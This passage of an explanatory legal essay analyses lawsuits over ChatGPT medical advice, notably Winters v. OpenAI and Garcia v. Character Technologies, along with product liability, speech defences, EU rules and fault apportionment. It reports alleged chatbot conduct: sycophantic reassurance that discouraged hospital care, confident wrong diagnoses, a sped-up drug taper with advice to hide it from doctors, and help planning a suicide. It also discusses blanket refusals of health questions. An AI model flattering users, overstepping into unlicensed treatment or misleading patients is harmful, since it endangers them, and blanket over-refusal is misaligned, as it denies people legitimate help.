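Some of his other evidence is weaker. He quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing an update it had withdrawn in April 2025, before his crisis began in June. He also cites Mount Sinai's finding that ChatGPT Health missed half of all emergencies. That figure comes from only four vignettes, and OpenAI launched the product six months after his injury.

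His lawyers also seem to have reused text from other cases. They argue that a consumer wouldn't expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", but that isn't what happened to Winters. They also cite rules for claims that outlive the injured person, even though he is alive. These mistakes are correctable, but they give OpenAI easy points to attack early in the case.

To prove causation, Winters has to show that the design was a substantial factor in his injury, but not that it was the only cause. OpenAI can answer that he had lost faith in doctors before he asked ChatGPT, and that his relatives and church members were urging him to get help.

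### Failure to warn

A maker must warn of dangers it knew about, or could have known about from the science of the time. Winters says OpenAI knew about the dangers. In its safety report on GPT-4o, the company acknowledged that emotional over-reliance and medical uses needed more research. Yet the only on-screen warning he describes was a small line saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

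OpenAI can point to the disclaimer in its terms, but few users read them. Its better argument is that a clearer warning would have changed nothing, since several people had already told Winters to go to hospital. He could reply that those people weren't available to answer his questions at midnight. A message in June saying that dizziness like his can come from a clot, and that ChatGPT couldn't rule one out, would have told him something new.

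The terms also cap OpenAI's liability, at $100 for someone who had subscribed only weeks earlier, but American courts probably won't enforce the cap. They generally don't let a manufacturer use contract terms to avoid strict liability when a defective consumer product injures someone.

GPT-4o's retirement also does little to help OpenAI, because a court would ask whether the product was defective when Winters used it. The same applies to OpenAI's statement that the model Sam Nelson used is no longer available. Winters cites OpenAI's stricter policy of October 2025 as a sign that it could have acted sooner. California courts exclude later safety measures as proof of negligence but have allowed them in strict liability claims, so the policy could help some of his claims and not others.

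### Practising medicine without a licence

Winters uses California's ban on practising medicine without a licence to prove negligence. Under a California rule of evidence, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if the defendant broke a law, the breach caused the injury, the law existed to prevent that kind of injury, and the injured person belonged to the group the law protects. OpenAI would then have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

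He offers detailed evidence that ChatGPT practised medicine. It diagnosed dysautonomia, wrote a schedule of supplement doses for morning, midday and evening, told him when to take hydroxyzine (a sedating antihistamine), and approved a combination of two antidepressants with little warning about side effects. A doctor who did this without a licence would face serious legal consequences.

OpenAI could argue that it supplies software and doesn't treat patients, just as a publisher doesn't practise medicine by selling a medical handbook. That comparison is weak when the chatbot has written a dosing schedule for one man. OpenAI could also argue that the law protects patients in California, whereas Winters lives in Florida.

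The hardest part is linking the missing licence to the injury, because the lack of a licence didn't itself cause the clots. On his account, ChatGPT's bad advice did, and he would have to prove that anyway. The presumption helps him prove carelessness but not causation.

Other plaintiffs are making the same argument. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine when it designed the taper for her epilepsy drug, according to Law360. Their facts may fit the argument better, because California exempts some unlicensed practitioners from its ban on practising medicine without a licence, but not those who recommend stopping a prescribed drug.

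Lawyers are also testing developer liability outside medicine. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* describes a suit by the company Nippon, which says it had to deal with 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements that its opponent prepared with ChatGPT. OpenAI said the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever".

A win on this theory would have broad effects, because licensing law applies whether or not the advice was right. If it is unlawful for ChatGPT to give Winters a tailored diagnosis, it is also unlawful for it to give one that correctly sends another user to hospital.

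### Implying a licence

California has a newer and narrower law, in force since January 2026. It bars an AI system's advertising or functions from using any "term, letter, or phrase" implying that a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice. State authorities can enforce it, and Winters argues that breaking it also proves negligence.

This is probably his weakest claim. His injury came in July 2025, almost six months before the law took effect, and courts rarely apply a new duty to past conduct. The complaint also doesn't quote ChatGPT calling itself a doctor or claiming a licence. Winters argues that ChatGPT implied it had a licence through its confident tone and its use of his medical history, but that is a strained reading of a law about terms, letters and phrases.

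The law fits apps like Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, much better than it fits general-purpose chatbots. Character.AI offered some characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist", according to a mother who sued over her 14-year-old son's suicide. Even in that case, the judge noted that she never alleged her son believed the characters held licences.

### The claim against Sam Altman

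An executive isn't personally liable for a company's product merely because he runs the company. Winters therefore relies on a rule called negligent undertaking, under which someone who voluntarily takes over another party's safety duty can be liable if he performs it carelessly and makes harm more likely.

He alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took charge of safety work on GPT-4o and squeezed months of testing into days so that the model could launch in May 2024, a day ahead of a competitor. For evidence he quotes two former employees. Jan Leike, who had led safety research, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, an engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" work. Both support the broader claim that safety work suffered, but neither says that Altman took over the testing himself, and the complaint cites no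 document or witness for that allegation.

Causation is a further problem. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in January, March and April 2025, between its launch and Winters's crisis, and he blames those updates for making it more human and more personal. If the updates played a large part in his crisis, the rushed testing of 2024 played a smaller one. The claim may still be useful to him, since it gives his lawyers a reason to demand Altman's messages. Wan's family has sued Altman too, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026).

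### What Winters wants the court to order

Winters wants compensation, punitive damages, and court orders that would change ChatGPT for everyone. He seeks the orders partly under California's unfair competition law, which allows refunds and injunctions but not damages.

| Order requested | Effect for someone in his position | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| End the conversation when someone needs immediate medical help | Might send him to hospital, if the last message said to call 911 | A frightened person loses guidance |
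| Fixed refusals to diagnose or advise on treatment, which users can't get round | No diagnosis of dysautonomia, but no suggestion of a clot either | Anyone asking what a symptom means loses the answer |
| Warnings about dependence and dangerous medical advice | Might make him more sceptical | Small |
| Destroy GPT-4o and delete what OpenAI built from its users' data | None | Could disrupt later models |
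| Pause OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe | None, as he used ordinary ChatGPT | Users lose help with their records |

The request for fixed refusals is the most far-reaching and the hardest to justify. In his last weeks at home, the most useful thing ChatGPT could have told him was that his symptoms might mean a clot and that he should go to hospital at once. That is arguably a diagnosis, so a filter on all diagnoses could have blocked it. A narrower order, such as a ban on advising anyone to put off care, would address his complaint and block far fewer useful answers.

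### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and courts generally don't treat ideas or information as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court applying California law rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after trusting a book on wild mushrooms. The court reasoned that the physical book was a product but the mistaken advice in it wasn't. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like instruments.

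The main ruling on chatbots so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from a mother's suit against the maker of Character.AI in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The company argued that its app was a service. Judge Anne Conway held that it was a product so far as the mother's claims arose from defects in the app and not from the "ideas or expressions" within it. The app's failure to check ages and its use of human mannerisms fell under design, and the characters' remarks about suicide under ideas or expressions.

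Conway was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, so she had to assume the mother's allegations were true. She also let the negligence claims proceed, because a company that releases a product with a foreseeable risk it can control owes a duty to reduce that risk.

Conway's distinction between design and content helps Winters with the features he complains about but hurts him on the advice itself. Stored memories, flattery and the missing referrals are part of the design, while "You have dysautonomia" looks more like the contents of the mushroom book. He will argue that the design produced the words. Conway accepted a version of that argument, reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. A judge who applied the distinction more strictly could dismiss much of his case.

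The ruling also matters to companies that build health apps on someone else's model. Conway allowed claims against Google on the theory that it made a component of Character.AI's product, since it had allegedly supplied the company with technology and tailored computing services. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) takes this as a sign that liability can extend beyond the company that sells the app. A developer whose model runs inside a symptom app might therefore be liable alongside the app company if the model itself was defective or the developer took a substantial part in integrating it into the app.

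### Is its advice protected speech?

The First Amendment limits lawsuits over speech as well as laws against it. Character.AI argued that the whole suit had to fail because its users had a right to receive its chatbots' output. Judge Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. But at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, because the company had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining how they were alike. She also doubted that words generated by a model express any human choice.

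FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling "misses the mark". These free-speech advocates have a point about the chatbot's words, because if its explanation of atrial fibrillation weren't speech at all, a state could ban it without raising any First Amendment question. The law professor Bambauer notes in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* that Conway limited her refusal to that stage of the case. No higher court reviewed the ruling, because a defendant can't automatically appeal such a ruling immediately and the parties later settled on confidential terms.

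Calling the output speech wouldn't end a medical case, though, because a doctor's advice is also speech and patients regularly sue over it. Those claims depend on a relationship in which the doctor takes responsibility for the patient, and the writer of a mushroom book has no such relationship with a reader. ChatGPT falls between the two because it tailors its advice as a doctor does, but OpenAI says it has taken on no patients.

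Winters's claim that ChatGPT practised medicine badly best describes what happened to him, but it is also the most exposed to a speech defence because it is entirely about the content of the chatbot's answers. Although his design claims are safer, they address the bad advice only indirectly.

### Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 US law, prevents a website from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. If a stranger posts dangerous dosing advice on a forum, the injured reader can sue the stranger but generally not the forum.

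*Garcia* decided nothing about Section 230, which the order never mentions, though commentators disagree about this. Judge Conway addressed the company's main arguments, which concerned speech and the meaning of "product".

The immunity's wording seems a poor fit for a chatbot. It covers only other people's information, and anyone even partly responsible for creating information counts as a provider of it. Nobody else wrote that Winters should wait for eight to ten more episodes. OpenAI could argue that its model recombines what others have written, or that his prompts shaped the answers, but a company seems at least partly responsible for a new sentence its software composes. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI.

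The immunity would more plausibly apply if a chatbot copied a passage from a health website and named the source. Chatbots now often mix quotation and summary, so a court might have to separate the two within a single answer.

### The coordinated cases

Other plaintiffs may get answers to these questions before Winters does. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brought together twelve suits against OpenAI from several counties and recommended San Francisco as the venue. OpenAI supported the move, while the plaintiffs in two of the suits opposed it. The judge paused all the cases, including any challenge to the complaints, until a trial judge took over. The court does not seem to have ruled since then on whether ChatGPT is a product.

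These cases are mainly about psychological harm. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one in which the parents of Zane Shamblin, 23, allege that GPT-4o caused his mental illness and suicide. But the legal theories are nearly the same as Winters's, and some of the lawyers are the same. The plaintiffs in the first eight cases blame the chatbot's stored memories, imitation of human empathy and excessive agreement, and they admit that little appellate law exists to guide the court. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) interprets the order as the start of large-scale product litigation.

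OpenAI's best defence in some other suits would be weaker in a medical one. It is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Winters, by contrast, told ChatGPT his symptoms and blood pressure readings, and repeatedly asked whether it was sure he didn't need a doctor.

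State governments can also sue, usually under consumer protection laws that don't require them to prove how a particular patient was hurt. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against the company on 14 October 2026. Many of the claims resemble those that states had just settled with Meta over teenagers and social media, so medical advice is probably not their main subject. A state that did sue over health advice could make its case by comparing OpenAI's advertising with its disclaimers.

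### Europe's new product liability rules

European patients will soon have an easier route to compensation than Winters. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

Suppose a company releases a new chatbot in France in January 2027, and it tells a woman with a blood clot that she has strained a muscle. If she sues, she has to prove that the chatbot was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the court must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and how the company presents it. A disclaimer is part of the presentation, but it doesn't make a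 use unforeseeable when millions of people ask chatbots about their symptoms every week.

The directive also helps her prove her case. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and the court will presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once she shows that it is likely. The company can't use its terms to exclude or cap its liability to her. It remains responsible for defects that its own updates introduce, and the directive covers a free service if the company supplies it commercially.

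The developer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has excluded that defence. It can also argue that the French woman's complaint is about information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. The EU's highest court took that view under the old rules in 2021, when it held that a newspaper was not a defective product. Its column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a woman suffered a toxic reaction. The French woman would answer that a chatbot that never asks about a swollen leg has a faulty design. European courts would then face the same distinction that Conway drew.

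Chatbots that were on the market before the deadline remain under the old 1985 directive, which didn't mention software. That gap should close fairly quickly, because developers keep replacing their models and a substantial change can count as a new product. In the meantime, there may be disputes about which updates are substantial.

Patients get no similar help when they sue doctors and hospitals. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have given injured people access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient whose doctor relied on a chatbot therefore has to prove the doctor's negligence under national law without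 those presumptions, which may lead more claimants to sue the developer.

### For and against making developers pay

The case for developer liability begins with foreseeable use. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, advertises how well the chatbot answers them, and receives each question before its model replies. It can therefore expect some people to act on the answers.

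OpenAI also controls the design. Winters couldn't change how GPT-4o stored memories or when it suggested seeing a doctor, and his doctors didn't know what it was telling him. If OpenAI pays for injuries that a better design would have prevented, it has a financial reason to find that design. It earns money from the product and can spread the cost over all its users, while an injured person bears the loss alone. If the developer weren't liable, some patients would have nobody to claim from, including those who consulted no clinician and those whose doctor missed an error that most careful doctors would also have missed.

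The case against starts from the same 300 million users. If a bad answer seriously injured one weekly user in ten million, that would be 30 people a week, or about 1,560 a year. At $2 million each, OpenAI would owe more than $3 billion a year, even if ChatGPT helped far more people than it hurt. A company that pays for the harm but isn't paid for most of the benefit has a reason to answer fewer health questions than would be good for the public.

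Refusing medical questions is an easy way for a developer to limit its liability. Nobody is likely to win a lawsuit because a chatbot told them to see a doctor, even if they couldn't get an appointment for three weeks. People with no other help would lose most, and some would move to free models that run on their own computers, which have weaker safeguards and perhaps no company to sue. Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had a similar effect in the 1980s, when they drove several American manufacturers out of the market. Congress created a compensation fund in 1986 to keep the rest.

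These objections are much stronger against liability for every wrong answer than against liability for design. At that scale, even an excellent chatbot will be wrong thousands of times a day, as doctors collectively are, and if developers were liable for each mistake, refusing to answer would be their safest business decision. But OpenAI can stop a chatbot from praising someone for staying away from hospital without making it refuse to discuss dizziness. If a court asked whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, the company would not be liable for many errors, though some injured people would get nothing. The $3 billion estimate would also shrink, since it assumes that every serious injury leads to a successful claim.

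## How much of the fault is the patient's, and how is the rest divided?

A patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice usually deserves less than half of the blame, though she deserves more if she ignored someone who had examined her. In American courts, her share of the fault normally reduces her compensation and in some states eliminates it. No jury seems to have divided the fault for a chatbot's medical advice yet, so any percentages are guesses.

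### Choosing to act on the answer

A competent adult patient can refuse surgery, stop a drug or follow a diet that her doctor thinks foolish, and she has a right to read about her options first. That freedom seems to bring some responsibility for the result. She has also accepted terms of use with a warning not to rely on the chatbot's output, and she knows things that nobody else does, such as which tablets she really takes.

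OpenAI has already blamed a user in court, in a case about suicide. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. TechSpot reports that the company blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" and cited a term about not relying on output. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objects that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI would find it harder to call medical use unforeseeable, since it advertises how many people ask ChatGPT about their health.

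The argument for blaming the patient is most convincing when the patient rejected better advice or reworded a question until the chatbot gave the answer they wanted. Sam Nelson got his answer by changing "high dose" to "moderate amount". Scott Winters arguably rejected better advice, because relatives and church members were telling him to go to hospital. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that OpenAI replied to his suit partly by saying that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care. That doesn't help OpenAI much, because it implies that the model Winters used was worse at it.

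### What a patient can't check

A doctor who doubts a dose can look it up and understand what she finds, but a patient who asks why her leg hurts usually lacks the background to do the same. She may also be frightened or short of money, and a wrong answer sounds as confident as a right one. Winters's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, complains in MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* that ChatGPT "acted like a medical authority while having none of the responsibility".

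Bowen Wan had several of these difficulties at once. According to WPXI, she was having trouble with her memory and speech, and after her employer eliminated her job, she feared this would keep her from finding another. She asked ChatGPT to help her reduce her epilepsy drug. It allegedly wrote a schedule that took her off the drug in about 25 days, then sped up the schedule. Her family says she had seizures during this time and that ChatGPT described her symptoms as part of recovery. She was also lonely, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026).

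Wan raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times. ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them. Someone who asks that often isn't indifferent to the danger, though she kept asking the source that was wrong. A jury could still give her some of the fault, because she had doctors and knew she was having seizures. OpenAI would struggle to blame her for keeping the plan from her doctors if, as the family alleges, ChatGPT advised her to.

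Courts compare an injured person's conduct with that of a reasonable person in the same circumstances, including what the chatbot said. A man who believes a chatbot's wrong answer that his chest pain is a pulled muscle has a fairly good reason to stay at home. That answer therefore helps cause the injury and also partly excuses the patient.

Muldowney and Bender (2025), in *OpenAI Tries to Shift Responsibility to Users*, accuse OpenAI of moving the blame for bad medical advice onto the people who receive it. They also think that nobody should use a chatbot for medical advice, which is in slight tension with the accusation, because users would be more to blame if that were common knowledge. Their criticism is stronger when applied to marketing, because a company can't easily fault people for trusting a product it presents as good at health questions.

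Blaming patients may also make them less safe, because a patient who expects a lecture is less likely to tell her doctor what the chatbot advised. Moëll and Sand Aronsson include respect and non-judgmental engagement among the principles of harm reduction.

### An imperfect adviser or none

For someone who can't get an appointment, the alternative to ChatGPT may be guesswork. Chua and colleagues think AI assistants could improve access through better initial guidance. They cite a survey in which nearly half of the people who used AI assistants had turned to them for psychological support, and 63.4% reported that their mental health had improved. This is weak evidence of benefit, because people who feel better after using something tend to credit it, but it suggests that many users value the help.

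If no better help was available, the patient wasn't careless to ask the chatbot. The lack of other help is a weaker defense for OpenAI, because it is a good reason to answer health questions but doesn't excuse designing a chatbot that fails to ask about a swollen leg.

The main objection is that comparing the chatbot with no care is often wrong. In the Gallup survey, some people had skipped a visit they would otherwise have made, so the chatbot replaced a clinician. Others could have phoned a pharmacist. Poorer patients are more likely to depend on the chatbot because they can't afford a doctor, so they would bear more of the harm from its mistakes. A government that finds chatbots good enough for people without doctors may feel less pressure to provide doctors.

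Governments seem to accept part of the argument from access. Chua and colleagues report that the US agency that runs Medicare and the NHS in England both announced plans in 2025 to offer their own AI assistants to the public. A health service that tells patients to consult its assistant would find it much harder to blame them for doing so.

### How the patient's fault reduces the award

Suppose a clinic asks patients to describe their symptoms to a chatbot that runs on a developer's general-purpose model. A woman reports pain in her calf. The chatbot never asks about swelling and tells her she has probably strained a muscle. A nurse is supposed to review the conversation but doesn't. The woman becomes breathless, waits two days and nearly dies of a clot in her lungs. A jury values her losses at $1,000,000 and puts 20% of the fault on her, 30% on the clinic and 50% on the developer.

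Under comparative fault, the court subtracts her 20%, and she recovers $800,000. Most states use some version of this rule but differ on what happens as her share rises. *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States*, by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer (2018, updated June 2026), sorts the states by rule.

| Rule | Where | Patient 20% at fault | 50% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
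| Fault only reduces the award | 10 states, including California and Washington | $800,000 | $500,000 | $450,000 |
| No award above 50% | 25 states, including Florida and Texas | $800,000 | $500,000 in most | Nothing in most |
| No award at 50% or more | 10 states, including Colorado and Georgia | $800,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Any fault defeats the claim | Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, DC | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

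South Dakota, the remaining state, lets an injured person recover damages only if her own negligence was slight. The firm warns that some states don't apply these rules to product claims, so the same patient might do better suing the developer than suing the clinic.

Suppose the chatbot had told the woman to go to hospital if she became breathless, and she hadn't gone. The jury might put 55% of the fault on her, 15% on the clinic and 30% on the developer. She would recover $450,000 in California, but nothing in most of the country. Michigan would reduce her compensation for financial losses and refuse any for pain and suffering.

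In the states with the 50% limit, one percentage point can be worth half a million dollars to her, although nobody can measure fault that precisely. A small change in how a jury feels about people who trust chatbots could therefore decide a case. The rules have also been getting harsher. Florida let injured people recover whatever their share of the fault until March 2023, and Louisiana did the same for injuries that occurred before January 2026.

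Florida's rule could matter to Winters, who lives there but filed his suit in California. If the San Francisco court applied Florida law and a jury found him more than half at fault, he would get nothing from OpenAI. Under California law, his damages would only be reduced by his share of the fault. The Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026) applies the limit to product claims but not to medical negligence claims. A Florida patient who was 55% at fault might therefore still collect from a negligent clinic but not from the chatbot's developer.

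Defendants can also use assumption of risk, the defence that a person understood a danger and chose to face it. Many states now treat this mostly as a form of comparative fault. The defence normally requires knowledge of the particular danger, and a man in a recliner would not learn about blood clots from the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The defence is stronger if the chatbot warned a user that stopping a drug could cause seizures and she stopped it anyway. A company may argue instead that users accepted the risk in its terms, but that argument is probably no more likely to succeed than its cap on liability.

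### Who pays the $800,000

Several liability means that each defendant pays only its own share. Joint and several liability means that the patient can collect the whole award from any defendant, which must then try to recover the others' shares from them. If the clinic and the developer can both pay, she gets $800,000 either way, but if one of them can't, she gets less under several liability.

In California, the answer depends on the type of loss. Under *Civil Code section 1431.2*, as reproduced on Public.Law, each defendant pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain. Defendants remain jointly liable for economic damages, such as medical bills and lost wages. The California Supreme Court explains that voters created this split in 1986, and that until then each defendant could owe the full amount. Suppose $600,000 of the woman's loss is economic and $400,000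 is non-economic.

| Rule | Both can pay | Clinic can't pay | Developer can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several (Florida) | Clinic $300,000, developer $500,000 | She gets $500,000 | She gets $300,000 |
| Joint and several (Rhode Island) | She gets $800,000 from either | Developer pays $800,000 | Clinic pays $800,000 |
| Mixed (California) | Clinic $300,000, developer $500,000 | Developer pays $680,000 | Clinic pays $600,000 |

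The $680,000 is the developer's own $200,000 for pain and suffering plus all $480,000 of the economic damages left after the woman's 20% reduction.

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018) counts seven states with full joint liability, 14 with several liability and 29 with a mixture. The seven include the four states where any fault by the patient defeats a negligence claim, so a patient who shares the blame can rely on full joint liability only in Delaware, Massachusetts and Rhode Island.

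State rules on joint liability vary widely. According to the American Medical Association's *State Laws Chart I* (2026), Iowa makes a defendant jointly liable only if it bears at least half of the fault, and then only for economic damages. Under that rule, the developer in the example would have to cover the clinic's unpaid share of the woman's medical bills, but the clinic wouldn't have to cover the developer's.

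According to the law firm Kennedys, joint liability rests on the view that leaving an innocent person unpaid is more unfair than making a slightly responsible company pay too much. This reasoning is weaker when the patient is partly at fault, but it still applies because she didn't cause the clinic's bankruptcy.

Several liability also gives defendants a reason to blame people who haven't been sued. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* notes that some states let juries assign fault to these third parties and others forbid it. Florida allows it if the defendant proves that the third party was at fault. Under Florida law, OpenAI could argue that the paramedics who thought Winters was stable share the blame. Because Winters hasn't sued them, he would lose whatever percentage of his damages the jury assigned to them.

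### Who knew, who could have acted and who gained

Courts leave the percentages to juries, but three comparisons make the division less arbitrary.

| Party | What it usually knows | What it could do, and the cost | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Her symptoms and medicines, but not which details matter | See a clinician, which may cost a phone call or a large bill | Quick, private and often free help |
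| Clinician | The patient's record and what careful care involves | Check the answer, usually in minutes | Ideas and saved time |
| Hospital or app company | How people use the tool, if it asks or keeps logs | Test the tool and train staff, at moderate cost | Cheaper or faster service |
| Developer | The conversation, and error patterns across millions of others | Change the design for everyone, at high total cost but little per user | Users, fees and data |

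American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which failing to take a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a man with chest pain would pay $2,000 for an emergency visit, and a missed heart attack would cost him $300,000. If his true risk is one in 50, the expected loss is $6,000 and he should go. If ChatGPT's answer has led him to believe the risk is one in 1,000, the expected loss looks like $300, and staying home seems sensible because he can only act on the risk he knows about.

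If that man used ordinary ChatGPT on his own, the fault is divided between him and the developer. He deserves little of it if he described his pain honestly and the chatbot reassured him, but most of it if the chatbot told him to call an ambulance and he went to bed.

The division changes when a clinician is involved. In one of Moëll and Sand Aronsson's invented cases, a junior doctor sees a patient with unusual chest pain and slight changes on his heart tracing. She types the symptoms into a public chatbot, which ranks muscle pain and anxiety as the most likely causes. She puts off a blood test for heart damage and misses a heart attack. The patient did nothing wrong, so his share is zero. Most of the fault is the doctor's, because she had the tracing in front of her and the test is cheap. Her hospital will normally have to pay the damages. The developer's share is probably small if the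 chatbot ranked the causes reasonably, given what she typed, and included heart disease among them.

With an approved tool, more of the fault is the hospital's. In another of their examples, an intern uses a model built into the record system to summarise the night's events before ward rounds, and could miss a brief drop in a patient's oxygen level. The patient is again not at fault. The intern should have read the nurses' notes, but the hospital chose the tool, could have tested whether it left out such events, and decided how much time interns have before rounds. A developer that sold the tool for this purpose can't rely on a disclaimer written for the public.

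Who benefited from using the chatbot is the weakest guide to blame, because the patient benefits most when the answer is right. It is more useful for deciding who should help fund compensation when nobody was clearly careless.

### Ways to share the loss

Compulsory insurance would help patients when the defendant can't pay. A state could require any company that offers a health chatbot to carry liability insurance, as drivers must. Insurers might also insist on testing before they sold a policy. They would struggle to set a price, because nobody knows how often chatbots injure people. The risks are also linked, since one faulty update could harm thousands of users in the same week. Insurance also wouldn't help a patient who can't prove that anybody was at fault.

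A no-fault fund, financed by a levy on developers, would pay injured patients without that proof. At the invented rate of 1,560 serious injuries a year used earlier for developers' liability, paying $500,000 for each would take $780 million a year, or about $2.60 for each of ChatGPT's weekly health users. The levy would be modest even if the true rate were several times higher.

The fund would still have to decide which injuries a chatbot caused and which followed a chat by coincidence. The American vaccine fund simplifies this with a list of injuries and the period in which each must appear, but nobody could write such a list for a product that gives advice on almost any subject. A flat levy would also charge a careful developer as much per user as a careless one, so the fund would have to adjust each company's rate to the injury claims made against it.

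Indiana has a limited compensation fund for ordinary malpractice. According to the American Medical Association's chart, a health care provider pays at most $500,000 for an act of malpractice since July 2019, and the Patient Compensation Fund pays the rest, up to a combined total of $1.8 million. The patient must still prove malpractice, and the cap would leave someone who needs $5 million of lifetime care at least $3.2 million short.

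A safe harbour would protect a developer from some claims if its system had passed agreed tests. It could give complete immunity, cap the damages or make a court presume that the developer had been careful unless the patient proved otherwise. This would address the complaint that developers who test their models openly only create evidence against themselves. But a test of the model alone can miss what happens when people use it, as the Oxford trial showed, and the model may change soon after passing. Complete immunity would also leave the patient with the whole loss unless a fund paid her.

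Developers that joined the staged scheme proposed by Chua and colleagues would have to commit to shared liability and pass high-stakes questions to human clinicians. The proposal lists consumers among those who should share responsibility but doesn't specify how large each party's share would be. It also wouldn't cover people who keep using ordinary chatbots outside the scheme.
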